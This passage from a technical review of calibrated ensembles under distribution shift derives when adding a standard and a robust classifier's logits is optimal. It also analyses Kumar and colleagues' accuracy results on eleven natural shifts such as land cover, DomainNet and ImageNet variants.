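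The argument also assumes that all classes are equally common and that both models have full-vector calibration on ID data, which means that $P(y \mid s) = \text{softmax}(s)_y$ and likewise for $r$. Calibration in this sense doesn't require accuracy. With $K$ equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of $1/K$ on every input is calibrated.

### Why adding logits gives the correct probabilities

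Bayes' rule and the independence assumption give the probability of a class once both outputs are known, up to a factor that is the same for every class:

$$P(y \mid s, r) \propto P(y)\,P(s \mid y)\,P(r \mid y)$$

By Bayes' rule again, $P(s \mid y)$ is proportional to $P(y \mid s)/P(y)$, and the same holds for $r$. Substituting both leaves one $P(y)$ in the denominator:

$$P(y \mid s, r) \propto \frac{P(y \mid s)\,P(y \mid r)}{P(y)}$$

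When the classes are equally common, $P(y)$ is also the same for every class. The probability of each class is therefore proportional to $P(y \mid s)\,P(y \mid r)$. Because the models are calibrated, these two factors are the softmax probabilities, and their product is proportional to $e^{r_y + s_y}$. Hence

$$P(y \mid r, s) = \text{softmax}(r + s)_y$$

With two classes, the logit gap is the logarithm of the odds, so adding logits multiplies odds. Suppose the standard model gives odds of 4 to 1 for A, a probability of 0.8, and the robust model gives odds of 9 to 1 for B. The combined odds for A are 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31.

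Counting cases gives the same answer. Take 1,000 inputs from each class, with these numbers of inputs for each output:

| Output | Inputs from A | Inputs from B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model gives 4 to 1 for A | 400 | 100 |
| Robust model gives 9 to 1 for B | 50 | 450 |
| Both | 20 | 45 |

The first two rows match the stated odds, so both outputs are calibrated. The last row follows because the two models' outputs are independent within each class. For class A, the standard model gives its output on 40% of inputs and the robust model on 5%, so both outputs occur together on 2%, or 20 inputs. For class B, the rates are 10% and 45%, so they occur together on 4.5%, or 45 inputs. A is therefore correct in 20 of these 65 cases, or 31%.

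Proposition 4.1 follows almost immediately. For any pair of outputs, the chance that a prediction is correct equals the probability of the predicted class given those outputs. The class with the highest summed logit is always the most probable one, so no other rule that uses only the two outputs can be more accurate on ID data. Using one model and ignoring the other is such a rule, so the ensemble is at least as accurate as either model.

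The ensemble is strictly more accurate than both models only if each is sometimes the more confident one when they disagree. Combining a standard model that always has a confidence of 0.8 with a robust model that always has 0.9 gains nothing, because the ensemble always makes the robust model's prediction. If each model instead has a confidence of 0.95 on a random half of the inputs and 0.6 on the rest, each is 77.5% accurate alone. If their outputs are also independent given the label, the ensemble reaches about 86%, because a confident prediction often outweighs a less confident one that is wrong.

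The formula appears in earlier work. Cicconet (2013), in *On the Product Rule for Classification Problems*, derives multiplication of probabilities from the same two conditions, equally common classes and independence given the class. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, use it to combine features that relate to the label in the same way everywhere with features that don't. They too note that the weights are right only if both sets of predictions are calibrated.

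### How inflated logits take over the sum

Suppose overconfidence from training makes the standard model's logits $M$ times as large as they should be. This raises its odds to the power $M$. With $M = 3$, the 4 to 1 odds for A in the example become 64 to 1, and the combined odds become 64 to 9 for A, although B is more likely. Any $M$ above about 1.6 changes the prediction from B to A.

As $M$ grows, the ensemble comes to predict the standard model's class on nearly every input, so its accuracy on shifted data falls to the standard model's. A temperature of $M$ undoes the inflation.

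A related result holds for averaging two networks' weights instead of their outputs. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) analyse two simple two-layer models that use five features each. Multiplying both layers of one model by more than $\sqrt{5}$ makes its logits more than five times as large, so one of its features can outweigh all five of the other model's. They prove that this scaling lowers the averaged model's accuracy on shifted data.

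### Three kinds of shift

Proposition 4.1 says nothing about shifted data, because calibration on ID data doesn't carry over. Kumar and colleagues therefore define three kinds of shift by what each model's output implies about the label after the shift:

| Shift | True probabilities given the standard model's output | True probabilities given the robust model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed features | $\text{softmax}(\tau s)$ | $\text{softmax}(\tau r)$, with the same $\tau$ |
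| Missing features | equal for all classes, and $s = 0$ | $\text{softmax}(\alpha r)$ |
| Anticorrelated features | $\text{softmax}(-\beta s)$ | $\text{softmax}(\alpha r)$ |

Here $\tau$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that the developer doesn't know.

Under suppressed features, both models' evidence weakens by one common factor. With $\tau = 0.5$, an output of 16 to 1 is really worth only 4 to 1, and an output of 9 to 1 is worth 3 to 1. Satellite data might behave like this if a model has learned features of the landscape that are less common in other countries. (The definition also allows $\tau$ above 1, where the evidence becomes stronger.)

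Missing features are absent from the shifted data altogether. In Kumar and colleagues' example, a model learns to recognise bears from pictures of black bears and sloth bears, and the shifted data contain brown bears and polar bears. If the standard model relies on the sloth bear's shaggy mane, the feature it needs is missing from the shifted data. The definition requires its logits to be zero on these inputs, which gives every class the same probability.

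Anticorrelated features indicate the wrong class under shift. In the Waterbirds training data, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The shifted data swaps these backgrounds, so the more strongly the standard model favours a class because of the background, the less likely that class is to be correct.

### Proof that the ensemble is at least as accurate under suppressed or missing features

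By Proposition 4.2, the ensemble is at least as accurate on shifted data as either model alone when the shift involves suppressed features, missing features or a mixture of the two. This result again requires the classes to be equally common and the models' outputs to be independent given the label.

For suppressed features, imagine multiplying both models' logits by $\tau$. By definition, the rescaled models are calibrated on the shifted data, so the derivation above applies to them and the true probabilities are

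$$P(y \mid r, s) = \text{softmax}(\tau r + \tau s)_y = \text{softmax}\bigl(\tau(r + s)\bigr)_y$$

Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which class scores highest. The class with the highest $r + s$ is therefore also the most probable, and the ensemble predicts it without an estimate of $\tau$. No other combination of the two outputs is more accurate on this shifted data.

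This also shows how an ensemble can stay accurate when it is no longer calibrated. With odds of 4 to 1 for A and 9 to 1 for B, and $\tau = 0.5$, the true odds are 2 to 3, so B is correct 60% of the time. The ensemble predicts B, the more likely class, but with a confidence of 0.69.

For missing features, $s = 0$, so $r + s = r$ and the ensemble makes the same predictions as the robust model. The standard model does no better than chance, with an accuracy of $1/K$. The robust model's top class has a true probability of at least $1/K$ on every input, so the robust model, and therefore the ensemble, is at least as accurate as the standard model.

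The argument extends to mixtures of shifts because the error rate on a mixture is the weighted average of the error rates on its parts. If the ensemble is 4 points more accurate than the robust model on inputs with suppressed features and equally accurate on inputs with missing features, it is 2 points more accurate on an even mixture. The ensemble applies the same rule to every input, so nobody needs to know which part an input belongs to.

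The result still holds if $\tau$ differs between groups of inputs, so that the evidence weakens slightly in one group and a great deal in another. Within each group, though, both models' evidence must weaken by the same factor, and the other assumptions must hold.

### Why the ensemble falls between the two models under anticorrelated features

For anticorrelated features, the ensemble is at least as accurate as the standard model but no more accurate than the robust one (Proposition 4.3). In the derivation, the true class probabilities are $\text{softmax}(\alpha r - \beta s)$, so a class is more likely to be correct when the robust model's logit for it is higher or the standard model's is lower.

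When the ensemble and the robust model predict different classes for an input, the robust model's class has the higher $r$. The ensemble's class has the higher total $r + s$, so the standard model must give it a higher $s$. Both the lower $r$ and the higher $s$ make the ensemble's class less likely to be correct than the robust model's, so the robust model does at least as well on every such input.

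The comparison with the standard model works the same way. When the ensemble picks a different class from the standard model, that class has a lower $s$, so it must have a higher $r$. Both differences make the ensemble's class more likely to be correct.

Suppose the standard model gives odds of 9 to 1 for A because of the background, and the robust model gives 4 to 1 for B. The ensemble predicts A. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the standard model's output is actually evidence of 9 to 1 for B, and the true odds are 36 to 1 for B. The best rule would subtract the standard model's logits instead of adding them, but this can't be learned from labelled ID data. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the ensemble's accuracy did fall between those of the two models on all three datasets with anticorrelated features.

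### When one model's evidence weakens more than the other's

The common-factor condition is hard to meet because developers build a robust model so that its evidence will stay more reliable under a shift than the standard model's.

Let the standard model give 19 to 1 for A and the robust model 4 to 1 for B. The summed logits give 19 to 4, so the ensemble predicts A. What the ensemble should predict depends on how much each model's evidence has weakened:

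| Change under the shift | True odds, A to B | More likely class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 to 4 | A |
| Both models' odds to the power 0.2 | 1.8 to 1.3 | A |
| Only the standard model's odds to the power 0.2 | 1.8 to 4 | B |

In the last row, B is correct with probability about 0.69, so the robust model alone would have made the better prediction. This case involves neither suppressed nor missing features, and Proposition 4.2 doesn't cover it.

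The factors don't have to be exactly equal, however. If the standard model's odds are raised to the power $a$ and the robust model's to the power $b$, A remains the better prediction in this example as long as $a/b$ is above 0.47. The standard model's evidence can therefore weaken considerably more than the robust model's before the ensemble makes the wrong prediction. The threshold is closer to 1 when the two models are almost equally confident.

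Even when the factors are unequal, the ensemble is at least as accurate as the standard model if $a$ is no greater than $b$. It chooses a different class from the standard model only when the robust model's logits favour the new class by at least as much as the standard model's favour the old one, and after the shift the robust model's logits should get at least as much weight. The ensemble is not guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the robust model, which is the comparison that matters if a developer mainly cares about shifted data.

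ID data can't show how far apart $a$ and $b$ will be. In the theory of Lin and colleagues, for example, every model is almost perfectly accurate on ID data, whatever mixture of dependable and spurious features it uses. They find that adding the logits usually raises accuracy on shifted data, but lowers it when one of the models has learned no dependable features. Calibrating on ID data wouldn't reveal this problem, since nearly full confidence would be justified there for both models.

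### Whether confidence falls when features disappear

Proposition 4.2 handles missing features only because the standard model's logits go to zero. A network whose features are missing could instead produce large logits from the rest of the input. If those logits no longer carry information about the label, the ensemble adds noise to the robust model's evidence.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) gives the assumption some support. It reports that, as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, which is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained to minimise log loss on equally common classes, that best prediction gives every class the same probability, as the definition of missing features requires.

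But this tends to happen far from the training data, and many harmful shifts are smaller. The linear model that Xie and colleagues used to explain the land-cover trade-off implies the opposite, because its errors grow with the distance from the training data.

The land-cover models of Kumar and colleagues show how far confidence can lag behind accuracy. These are averages after calibration on ID data:

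| Model | Confidence outside Africa | Accuracy outside Africa | Confidence in Africa | Accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.5% | 76.9% | 72.0% | 55.7% |
| Robust | 71.3% | 72.7% | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The standard model's accuracy fell by 21 points in Africa, but its confidence fell by less than 5. It was 6 points more confident there than the robust model and almost 5 points less accurate. The ensemble still matched the robust model in Africa, so higher average confidence in the robust model on shifted data can't explain the result. The ensemble can match the robust model because it combines the two models' predictions on each input, and average confidence doesn't determine which model is more confident on the inputs where they disagree.

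Lin and colleagues found a larger gap with CLIP when they compared the original model with a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. They tested both on ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them. The fine-tuned model was right on only 37%, yet its average confidence was above 70%. The original model was well calibrated by comparison. They also report that a temperature fitted on ID data doesn't correct the fine-tuned model's overconfidence on shifted data. In terms of the theory, the shift had weakened the two models' evidence by clearly different factors.

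### Models that share evidence

In practice, two models' predictions are unlikely to be fully independent given the label. For example, a cloudy satellite image would make both models more likely to make mistakes. When two models rely on the same evidence, adding their logits counts that evidence twice.

Suppose the standard and robust models are both calibrated and share a feature that favours A by 3 to 1. The standard model uses no other evidence, so it gives 3 to 1 for A. The robust model also uses separate evidence that favours B by 6 to 1, so it gives 2 to 1 for B. Counting the shared feature once would give 2 to 1 for B, but adding the logits counts it twice and gives 3 to 2 for A, so the ensemble predicts the wrong class.

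The land-cover models come close to a more extreme case, because the standard model receives all of the robust model's inputs plus the climate data. If the standard model used its inputs perfectly, its output would already contain everything the robust model could learn from the satellite series. On ID data, it would then be best to follow the standard model every time, even when the robust model was more confident. Real networks don't use their inputs perfectly, so the robust model can still help.

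In the theory of Lin and colleagues, the gain from adding logits depends directly on this overlap. Consider two models that each use $n_v$ dependable features and $n_s$ spurious ones, where each spurious feature stops matching the label with probability $p$ and takes a random value instead. The accuracy of one model on shifted data is an increasing function of

$$t = \frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

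If the models share no features, the ensemble's accuracy is the same function with $\sqrt{2}\,t$ in place of $t$, so it is higher. If they share all their spurious features, the formula gives $t$ again and the gain disappears.

They found the same in experiments on a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches, each a spurious feature. They trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. At one level of shift, the networks were 71.1% and 71.8% accurate alone and 78.6% accurate together. With just one coloured patch, both networks learned the same spurious feature and the ensemble gained little.

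The same theory gives another explanation for why ensembles help. Models that use different spurious features make different mistakes under shift, while the dependable features support the true class in each model. Adding logits can therefore give the right answer even when both models are wrong. Suppose a picture shows a dog with brown fur standing on grass. One model's logits for dog, cow and camel are 0.4, 0.6 and 0 because of the grass, and the other's are 0.4, 0 and 0.6 because of the fur. The sums are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, so the ensemble predicts dog. This explanation requires the models' logits to be on a similar scale, but it doesn't require the models to be calibrated.

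Violations of independence don't always reduce accuracy much. Eastwood and colleagues generated data in which the dependable feature directly influences the spurious one, so the two aren't independent given the label. Their method still reached 88.6% accuracy on shifted data, where the best possible was about 90% and the dependable feature alone allowed 75%. They suggest that the violation may have been weak in the shifted data. The result is only indirect evidence for ID-calibrated ensembles, because the method also refits the spurious-feature model on unlabelled shifted data.

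### Unequal class frequencies

When some classes are more common than others, $P(y)$ no longer cancels in the derivation. The correct combination is

$$P(y \mid r, s) = \text{softmax}(r + s - m)_y, \qquad m_y = \log P(y)$$

Each calibrated model already takes the class frequencies into account, so adding their logits counts these frequencies twice. Subtracting $m$ removes one copy.

The correction can change the prediction even when the models agree. Suppose 10% of locations are savanna and 90% are grassland, and both models give a probability of 0.3 for savanna. That is low, but it is three times the base rate, so each output is evidence for savanna:

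| Calculation | Odds, savanna to grassland | Probability of savanna |
|---|---|---|
| Logits added without correction | 9 to 49 | 0.16 |
| Logits added, then corrected | 81 to 49 | 0.62 |

Neither model predicts savanna alone, but their two independent pieces of evidence together make it the more likely class. With this correction term, Proposition 4.1 holds for any class frequencies. Kumar and colleagues did not include the term in their experiments.

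The correction also helps with missing features. If the standard model predicts the class frequencies when its features are missing, its logits become $m$. The ensemble's logits are then $r + m - m = r$, so its predictions again match the robust model's exactly. Without the correction, the standard model would bias the ensemble towards the common classes.

A different problem arises if the class frequencies change between the ID and the shifted data. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which two equally common classes shift to 20% and 80% of the data. Even a perfect classifier for the original data becomes miscalibrated, although the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In the running example, outputs of 4 to 1 for A and 9 to 1 for B combine to odds of 4 to 9 for A. If A now makes up 80% of the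 data, the correct odds are four times higher, 16 to 9, but the ensemble would still predict B.

If the new frequencies are known, the repair is simple. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) sets out the usual method, which adds the logarithm of the ratio of new to old frequency to each class's logit. For two independent models, with $m'$ for the logarithms of the new frequencies, the combined logits become

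$$r + s - 2m + m'$$

With two classes, this adds the same amount to the log odds on every input. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, any error in the log odds therefore stays the same size, but the resulting error in the probability may grow or shrink.

A developer without labels from the shifted data usually doesn't know the new class frequencies. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a method for estimating them, but the method assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class hasn't changed. Suppressed, missing and anticorrelated features all break that assumption.

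Propositions 4.2 and 4.3 can fail if the class frequencies change. Kumar and colleagues warn that a large change could make the ensemble less accurate than the robust model. To see how, suppose the models have these accuracies on shifted data:

| Model | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Overall, A at 50% | Overall, A at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 90% | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| Ensemble | 86% | 84% | 85% | 85.8% |

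The ensemble corrects many of the robust model's mistakes on B but makes a few new ones on A. This raises overall accuracy when the classes are equally common and lowers it when nearly every input belongs to A.

### Averaged probabilities and imperfect calibration

The propositions are about adding logits, whereas the recommended procedure averages probabilities. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) had already proved in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* that the two rules are equivalent on two-class tasks. All three propositions therefore apply to averaging on those tasks, as long as the classes are equally common.

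With more classes, only some of the results hold. If the standard model gives every class the same probability, averaging probabilities adds the same amount to each, so the ensemble still predicts the same class as the robust model. The argument for anticorrelated features also holds, because it uses only each model's ranking of the classes. But Proposition 4.1 and the result for suppressed features depend on the exact sum of the logits. In the earlier three-class example, adding logits predicted savanna and averaging probabilities predicted grassland. If both models were calibrated and independent, savanna would have a probability of 0.67 and grassland 0.24.

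Averaging can be derived as an approximation. Write each model's probability for a class as $P(y)(1 + \delta)$, where $\delta$ measures how far the output moves that class from its base rate. The exact rule multiplies the two probabilities and divides by $P(y)$:

$$P(y)(1+\delta_r)(1+\delta_s) \approx P(y)(1+\delta_r+\delta_s) = P(y \mid r) + P(y \mid s) - P(y)$$

The approximation drops the product $\delta_r\delta_s$, which is small only if both models' predictions stay close to the base rates. When the classes are equally common, $P(y)$ is constant, so the result ranks the classes in the same order as averaging does. *Multi-hypothesis classifier* (2019) warns that the approximation becomes very poor when the models have strong evidence, and a model with a confidence of 0.9 has strong evidence.

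Averaging has nevertheless long done well in practice. In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) compared several rules and found that adding probabilities did best, even though its derivation needs the most restrictive assumptions. They justify this result by analysing how sensitive each rule is to errors in the individual probabilities. Suppose a model gives the true class a probability of 0.001 when it should give 0.02. Multiplication makes that class's score 20 times too small, while averaging lowers it by less than 0.01. The theory of Kumar and colleagues assumes that such errors don't exist on ID data, so it leaves out this advantage of averaging.

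Such errors exist because matching average confidence to accuracy is a much weaker condition than full-vector calibration. In the earlier example of a model with two sizes of logit gap, confidence matching left the model's confidence at 0.95 on inputs where it was right 90% of the time. This confidence implies odds of about 20 to 1, but the true odds are 9 to 1. If the model favours A on such an input and a well-calibrated second model gives 12 to 1 for B, the ensemble predicts A, although the true odds are 12 to 9 for B. This can happen even on ID data.

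## Accuracy measured on eleven natural shifts

Real models violate several of the assumptions behind the propositions, so the evidence for ID-calibrated ensembles is mostly measured accuracy. Kumar and colleagues took trained models from earlier papers on robustness, so neither model had been trained with the ensemble in mind. They used the shifted data only for the final test.

### The datasets

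The nine pairs of models cover eleven natural shifts because the ImageNet pair has three shifted test sets. A shift is "natural" if nobody built it to reverse a spurious feature. Kumar and colleagues sort the shifts into geography, subpopulation (the same classes with different subcategories) and style.

| Dataset and task | ID data | Shifted data | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover (geography): six land types | Locations outside Africa | Africa | Spurious inputs removed |
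| Cropland (geography): farmland or not | Iowa, Missouri and Illinois | Indiana and Kentucky | Spurious inputs removed |
| iWildCam (geography): animal species | Over 200 wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places | CORAL |
| Living-17 (subpopulation): 17 kinds of animal | For bears, black bears and sloth bears | Brown bears and polar bears | Last layer only |
| Entity-30 (subpopulation): 30 categories, such as food | Some subcategories of each | Other subcategories | Last layer only |
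| DomainNet (style): objects and animals | Sketches | Photographs | Last layer only |
| CelebA (style): male or female | Portraits without hats | Portraits with hats | Spurious inputs removed |
| CIFAR-10 to STL (style): ten classes, such as dog | CIFAR-10 | STL, another image collection | Last layer only |
| ImageNet (style): 1,000 classes | ImageNet photographs | ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | Zero-shot CLIP |

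On Cropland, the inputs withheld from the robust model are location coordinates and extra vegetation bands. On CelebA, they are seven tags for attributes such as makeup or a beard.

In at least five of the nine pairs, at least one model was probably trained on unlabelled shifted data before ensembling. The robust models for Cropland, CelebA and land cover were pretrained on unlabelled inputs from both distributions. For Living-17 and Entity-30, both models start from a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images, and both datasets take their images from ImageNet. The results are therefore weaker evidence about models that have never been trained on shifted data.

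### Average accuracy

These are the averages over the nine ID test sets and the eleven shifted ones. The first, second and last rows are the averages that Kumar and colleagues report, and the other two follow from their per-dataset figures:

| Model used | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Whichever of the two is better on ID data | 89.8% | 68.7% |
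| Plain ensemble | 89.9% | 73.4% |
| ID-calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The third row gives the accuracy a developer without shifted labels would get by keeping the model with the higher ID accuracy for each task. The calibrated ensemble beats that policy by half a point on ID data and by almost 6 points on shifted data.

The ensemble leads the robust model by 2.2 points on shifted data, but nearly half of that lead comes from ImageNetV2, where zero-shot CLIP was the worse of the two single models and the ensemble beats it by 11.3 points. The ensemble also beats a harder baseline, the better single model on each shifted dataset, which a developer could identify only with labeled shifted data. That baseline averages about 73.2%, 1.4 points below the ensemble.

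On ID data, the ensemble matches or beats both of its members on eight of the nine datasets:

| ID data | Standard | Robust | Plain ensemble | ID-calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 76.9% | 72.7% | 77.4% | 77.2% |
| Cropland | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| iWildCam | 82.4% | 81.8% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Living-17 | 96.9% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Entity-30 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
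| DomainNet | 83.9% | 89.2% | 89.1% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 90.4% | 94.5% | 93.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 92.0% | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet | 81.7% | 68.4% | 82.1% | 82.0% |

CIFAR-10 is the exception, by 0.2 points. On ImageNet, adding a model that is 13 points less accurate raises accuracy by 0.3 points.

On shifted data, the ensemble matches or beats both members on ten of the eleven datasets. The values marked ≈ are worked out from the reported averages, confidences and calibration errors:

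| Shifted data | Standard | Robust | Plain ensemble | ID-calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 55.7% | 60.4% | 59.5% | 60.8% |
| Cropland | 85.6% | 89.8% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| iWildCam | 61.1% | 63.0% | 65.3% | 66.3% |
| Living-17 | 77.7% | 82.2% | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| Entity-30 | 60.7% | 63.2% | 64.6% | 64.7% |
| DomainNet | ≈55.5% | ≈87.5% | 78.7% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | 74.5% | 76.3% | 76.9% | 77.6% |
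| STL | ≈82.5% | 85.1% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5% | 61.9% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 48.2% | 52.0% | 52.3% |

DomainNet is the exception. Its robust model is about 32 points more accurate than its standard model on photographs, and the ensemble recovers 96% of that difference.

The ensemble improves most over its better member on ImageNet-Sketch (4.1 points) and iWildCam (3.3 points), where the two members are within 8 points of each other. It gains almost nothing on ImageNet-R, where they are 25 points apart. This is roughly as expected, since a much weaker model is rarely right when the stronger one is wrong.

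### How much of the gain comes from calibration

Without calibration, the ensemble is 1.1 points more accurate than the robust model on shifted data, and it matches or beats its better member on eight of the eleven shifted datasets. Calibrating the members before averaging adds another 1.1 points and raises the count to ten.

Across all 14 of their datasets, Kumar and colleagues report an average OOD accuracy of 73.1% for the plain ensemble and 74.7% for the calibrated one. These averages include the three datasets with anticorrelated features, for which they report accuracy on the worst-performing group instead of overall accuracy. Almost all of the 1.6-point gain comes from DomainNet (up 7.4 points) and Waterbirds (up 14.2), and the changes on the other twelve datasets nearly cancel out.

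Much of the average gain on the natural shifts also comes from DomainNet. Without it, the plain ensemble averages 72.9% over the remaining ten shifts and the calibrated ensemble 73.4%, a gain of less than half a point. The gain falls to about 0.3 points if the ensemble adds logits instead of averaging probabilities.

Calibration raises average ID accuracy over the nine natural datasets by only 0.3 points. This gain, too, comes entirely from DomainNet (2.1 points) and CelebA (1.1 points). They are the only two datasets on which the robust model is clearly more accurate than the standard one even on ID data, and on both the plain ensemble gave the standard model too much influence.

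### Unequal miscalibration explains most of the pattern

Calibration changes the models' relative influence mainly when their temperatures differ, so the gain should be largest where one model was much worse calibrated than the other. The next table sets the gain on shifted data beside each model's ID calibration error before any scaling, as Kumar and colleagues measured it. The last column gives the reported errors of the two accuracies, plain ensemble first:

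| Shifted data | ID ECE, standard | ID ECE, robust | Difference | Gain from calibration (points) | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| STL | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.2 | 0.4 | single run |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.2 | −0.2 | single run |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.2 | 0.3 | single run |
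| Cropland | 1.5% | 3.5% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Living-17 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| DomainNet | 8.5% | 5.8% | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.3, 0.2 |
| CelebA | 5.9% | 1.8% | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.9, 1.2 |
| Land cover | 6.7% | 1.3% | 5.4 | 1.3 | 1.0, 0.8 |
| iWildCam | 10.9% | 2.8% | 8.1 | 1.0 | single run |

Except on DomainNet, the gain rises fairly steadily with the difference, from close to zero where both models were already well calibrated to about one point where the standard model was much worse calibrated.

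DomainNet looks out of place because the ECE has no sign, so a model that is 6 points overconfident has the same ECE as one that is 6 points underconfident. The two DomainNet models appear to have been wrong in opposite directions. On the photographs, the robust model had an accuracy of about 87.5% and an ECE of 1.8% before calibration. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so its average confidence was at most about 89.3%. Calibration raised this to 92.6%, which means the model had been underconfident on the sketches. The standard model's confidence on the photographs apparently fell, from roughly 85% to 69%. The plain ensemble thus overweighted the worse model both because that model was overconfident and because the better one was underconfident, and the size of the mismatch is closer to the sum of the two ID calibration errors (14.3 points) than to their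 difference.

The accuracy difference between the two models also matters. It is 32 points on DomainNet and about 5 on land cover, so a badly weighted ensemble can lose much more accuracy on DomainNet. The difference is also large on ImageNet-R, but the two models there were about equally well calibrated, and the plain ensemble already matched the robust model. Calibration seems to make a big difference only when the models' confidence is badly mismatched and one model is much more accurate on the shifted data.

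An earlier experiment fits this account. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) reports that calibrating image classifiers before averaging them had only a small effect on the ensemble, and suggests this was because the classifiers were all only slightly underconfident.

### How reliable the small gains are

Only the DomainNet gain is much larger than the reported errors. The land-cover gain of 1.3 points is about the size of the errors on the two accuracies, and the gains on Entity-30, Living-17 and CelebA are no larger than the errors for those datasets. ImageNet and iWildCam have no error estimates because Kumar and colleagues had a single pair of models for each. For the three datasets with spurious inputs removed, they used the first three trained copies of each model.

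These errors probably overstate the doubt about the gain. The plain and calibrated ensembles contain the same models, so a poor training run lowers both accuracies, and much of the variation would cancel in the difference. Calibration also helped all nine pairs of models, counting ImageNet once with its three shifts averaged. If calibration were equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of that would be 1 in 512. So there is good evidence that calibration helps a little on natural shifts, but weak evidence of how much it helps on any particular one.

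On Cropland, ensembling also made accuracy more consistent across training runs. The standard model's accuracy in Indiana and Kentucky has a reported error of 5.8 points, so some of its three copies must have done far worse than others. The error is 0.2 points for the plain ensemble and 0.8 for the calibrated one. All three standard copies scored about 95.3% on ID data, so averaging with a robust model protected against a bad training run that could not have been detected from ID accuracy.

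### Pairs of the same kind of model

Combining any two models can give higher accuracy than using one, so part of the ensemble's advantage might come simply from having a second model. To check this, Kumar and colleagues also built ensembles of two standard models and of two robust models, calibrating every member. They report results for six datasets: Entity-30, DomainNet, CIFAR-10 to STL, Living-17, land cover and CelebA.

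| Ensemble | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| Two robust models | 89.7% | 76.2% |
| One of each | 91.8% | 76.5% |

Two standard models are far less accurate on shifted data than the mixed pair of one standard and one robust model, so adding a second model isn't enough by itself. But two robust models do almost as well as the mixed pair. The mixed pair is ahead on Entity-30 (by 0.9 points), STL (2.2) and land cover (0.3), and behind on DomainNet (by 1.4 points), Living-17 (0.2) and CelebA (0.4). A developer who cares only about shifted data would have little reason to include the standard model.

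The reason to include it is that the mixed pair is more accurate in-distribution, by 2.1 points on average. The mixed pair leads by 5.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on land cover, but trails by 0.7 on CelebA.

The mixed pair has higher average ID accuracy than two standard models because of DomainNet and CelebA, where the robust model is better than the standard one on ID data. On the other four datasets, two standard models average about 91.7% and the mixed pair 91.3%. Replacing one standard model with a robust one lowers ID accuracy by around 0.3 points on those four and raises accuracy on shifted data by 3.4 points, which is a very good tradeoff for most purposes.

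The pair of robust models may be a weaker control than it looks. On four of the six datasets, only the last layer of the robust model is trained. Two copies start from identical features and probably end up almost identical, so the second adds little. On STL, one robust model and two robust models both score 85.1%. On CelebA, where training changes the whole network, a second copy raises accuracy from 76.3% to 78.0%. A pair of robust models built by different methods might do better, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test one.

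### Earlier versions of the study

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues used six datasets in their 2021 workshop paper, *Calibrated Ensembles*. The abstract of the 2022 proceedings paper mentions ten natural shifts, and a longer version of the same paper mentions eleven. The supplement published with the proceedings already lists all eleven, so the two totals seem to differ because of how the shifts were counted, not because the experiments changed.

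In the workshop paper, the plain ensemble matched the standard model on ID data but was slightly less accurate than the robust model on shifted data, and calibration removed that loss. Over the later paper's eleven shifts, the plain ensemble is already more accurate than the robust model. The choice of datasets can explain the change. On the six datasets used to compare pairs, which may not be the workshop's six, the 2022 figures average about 75.8% for the robust model, 74.8% for the plain ensemble and 76.5% for the calibrated one. DomainNet again accounts for the difference, because it makes up a sixth of this average but only an eleventh of the larger one.

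### Independent evidence

The closest independent check comes from Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*. They averaged the probabilities of zero-shot CLIP and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet, using the same size of model as Kumar and colleagues, and tried every weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At equal weights this is a plain ensemble:

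| Test data | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Plain ensemble | Plain ensemble in Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.3% | 81.3% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 70.6% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
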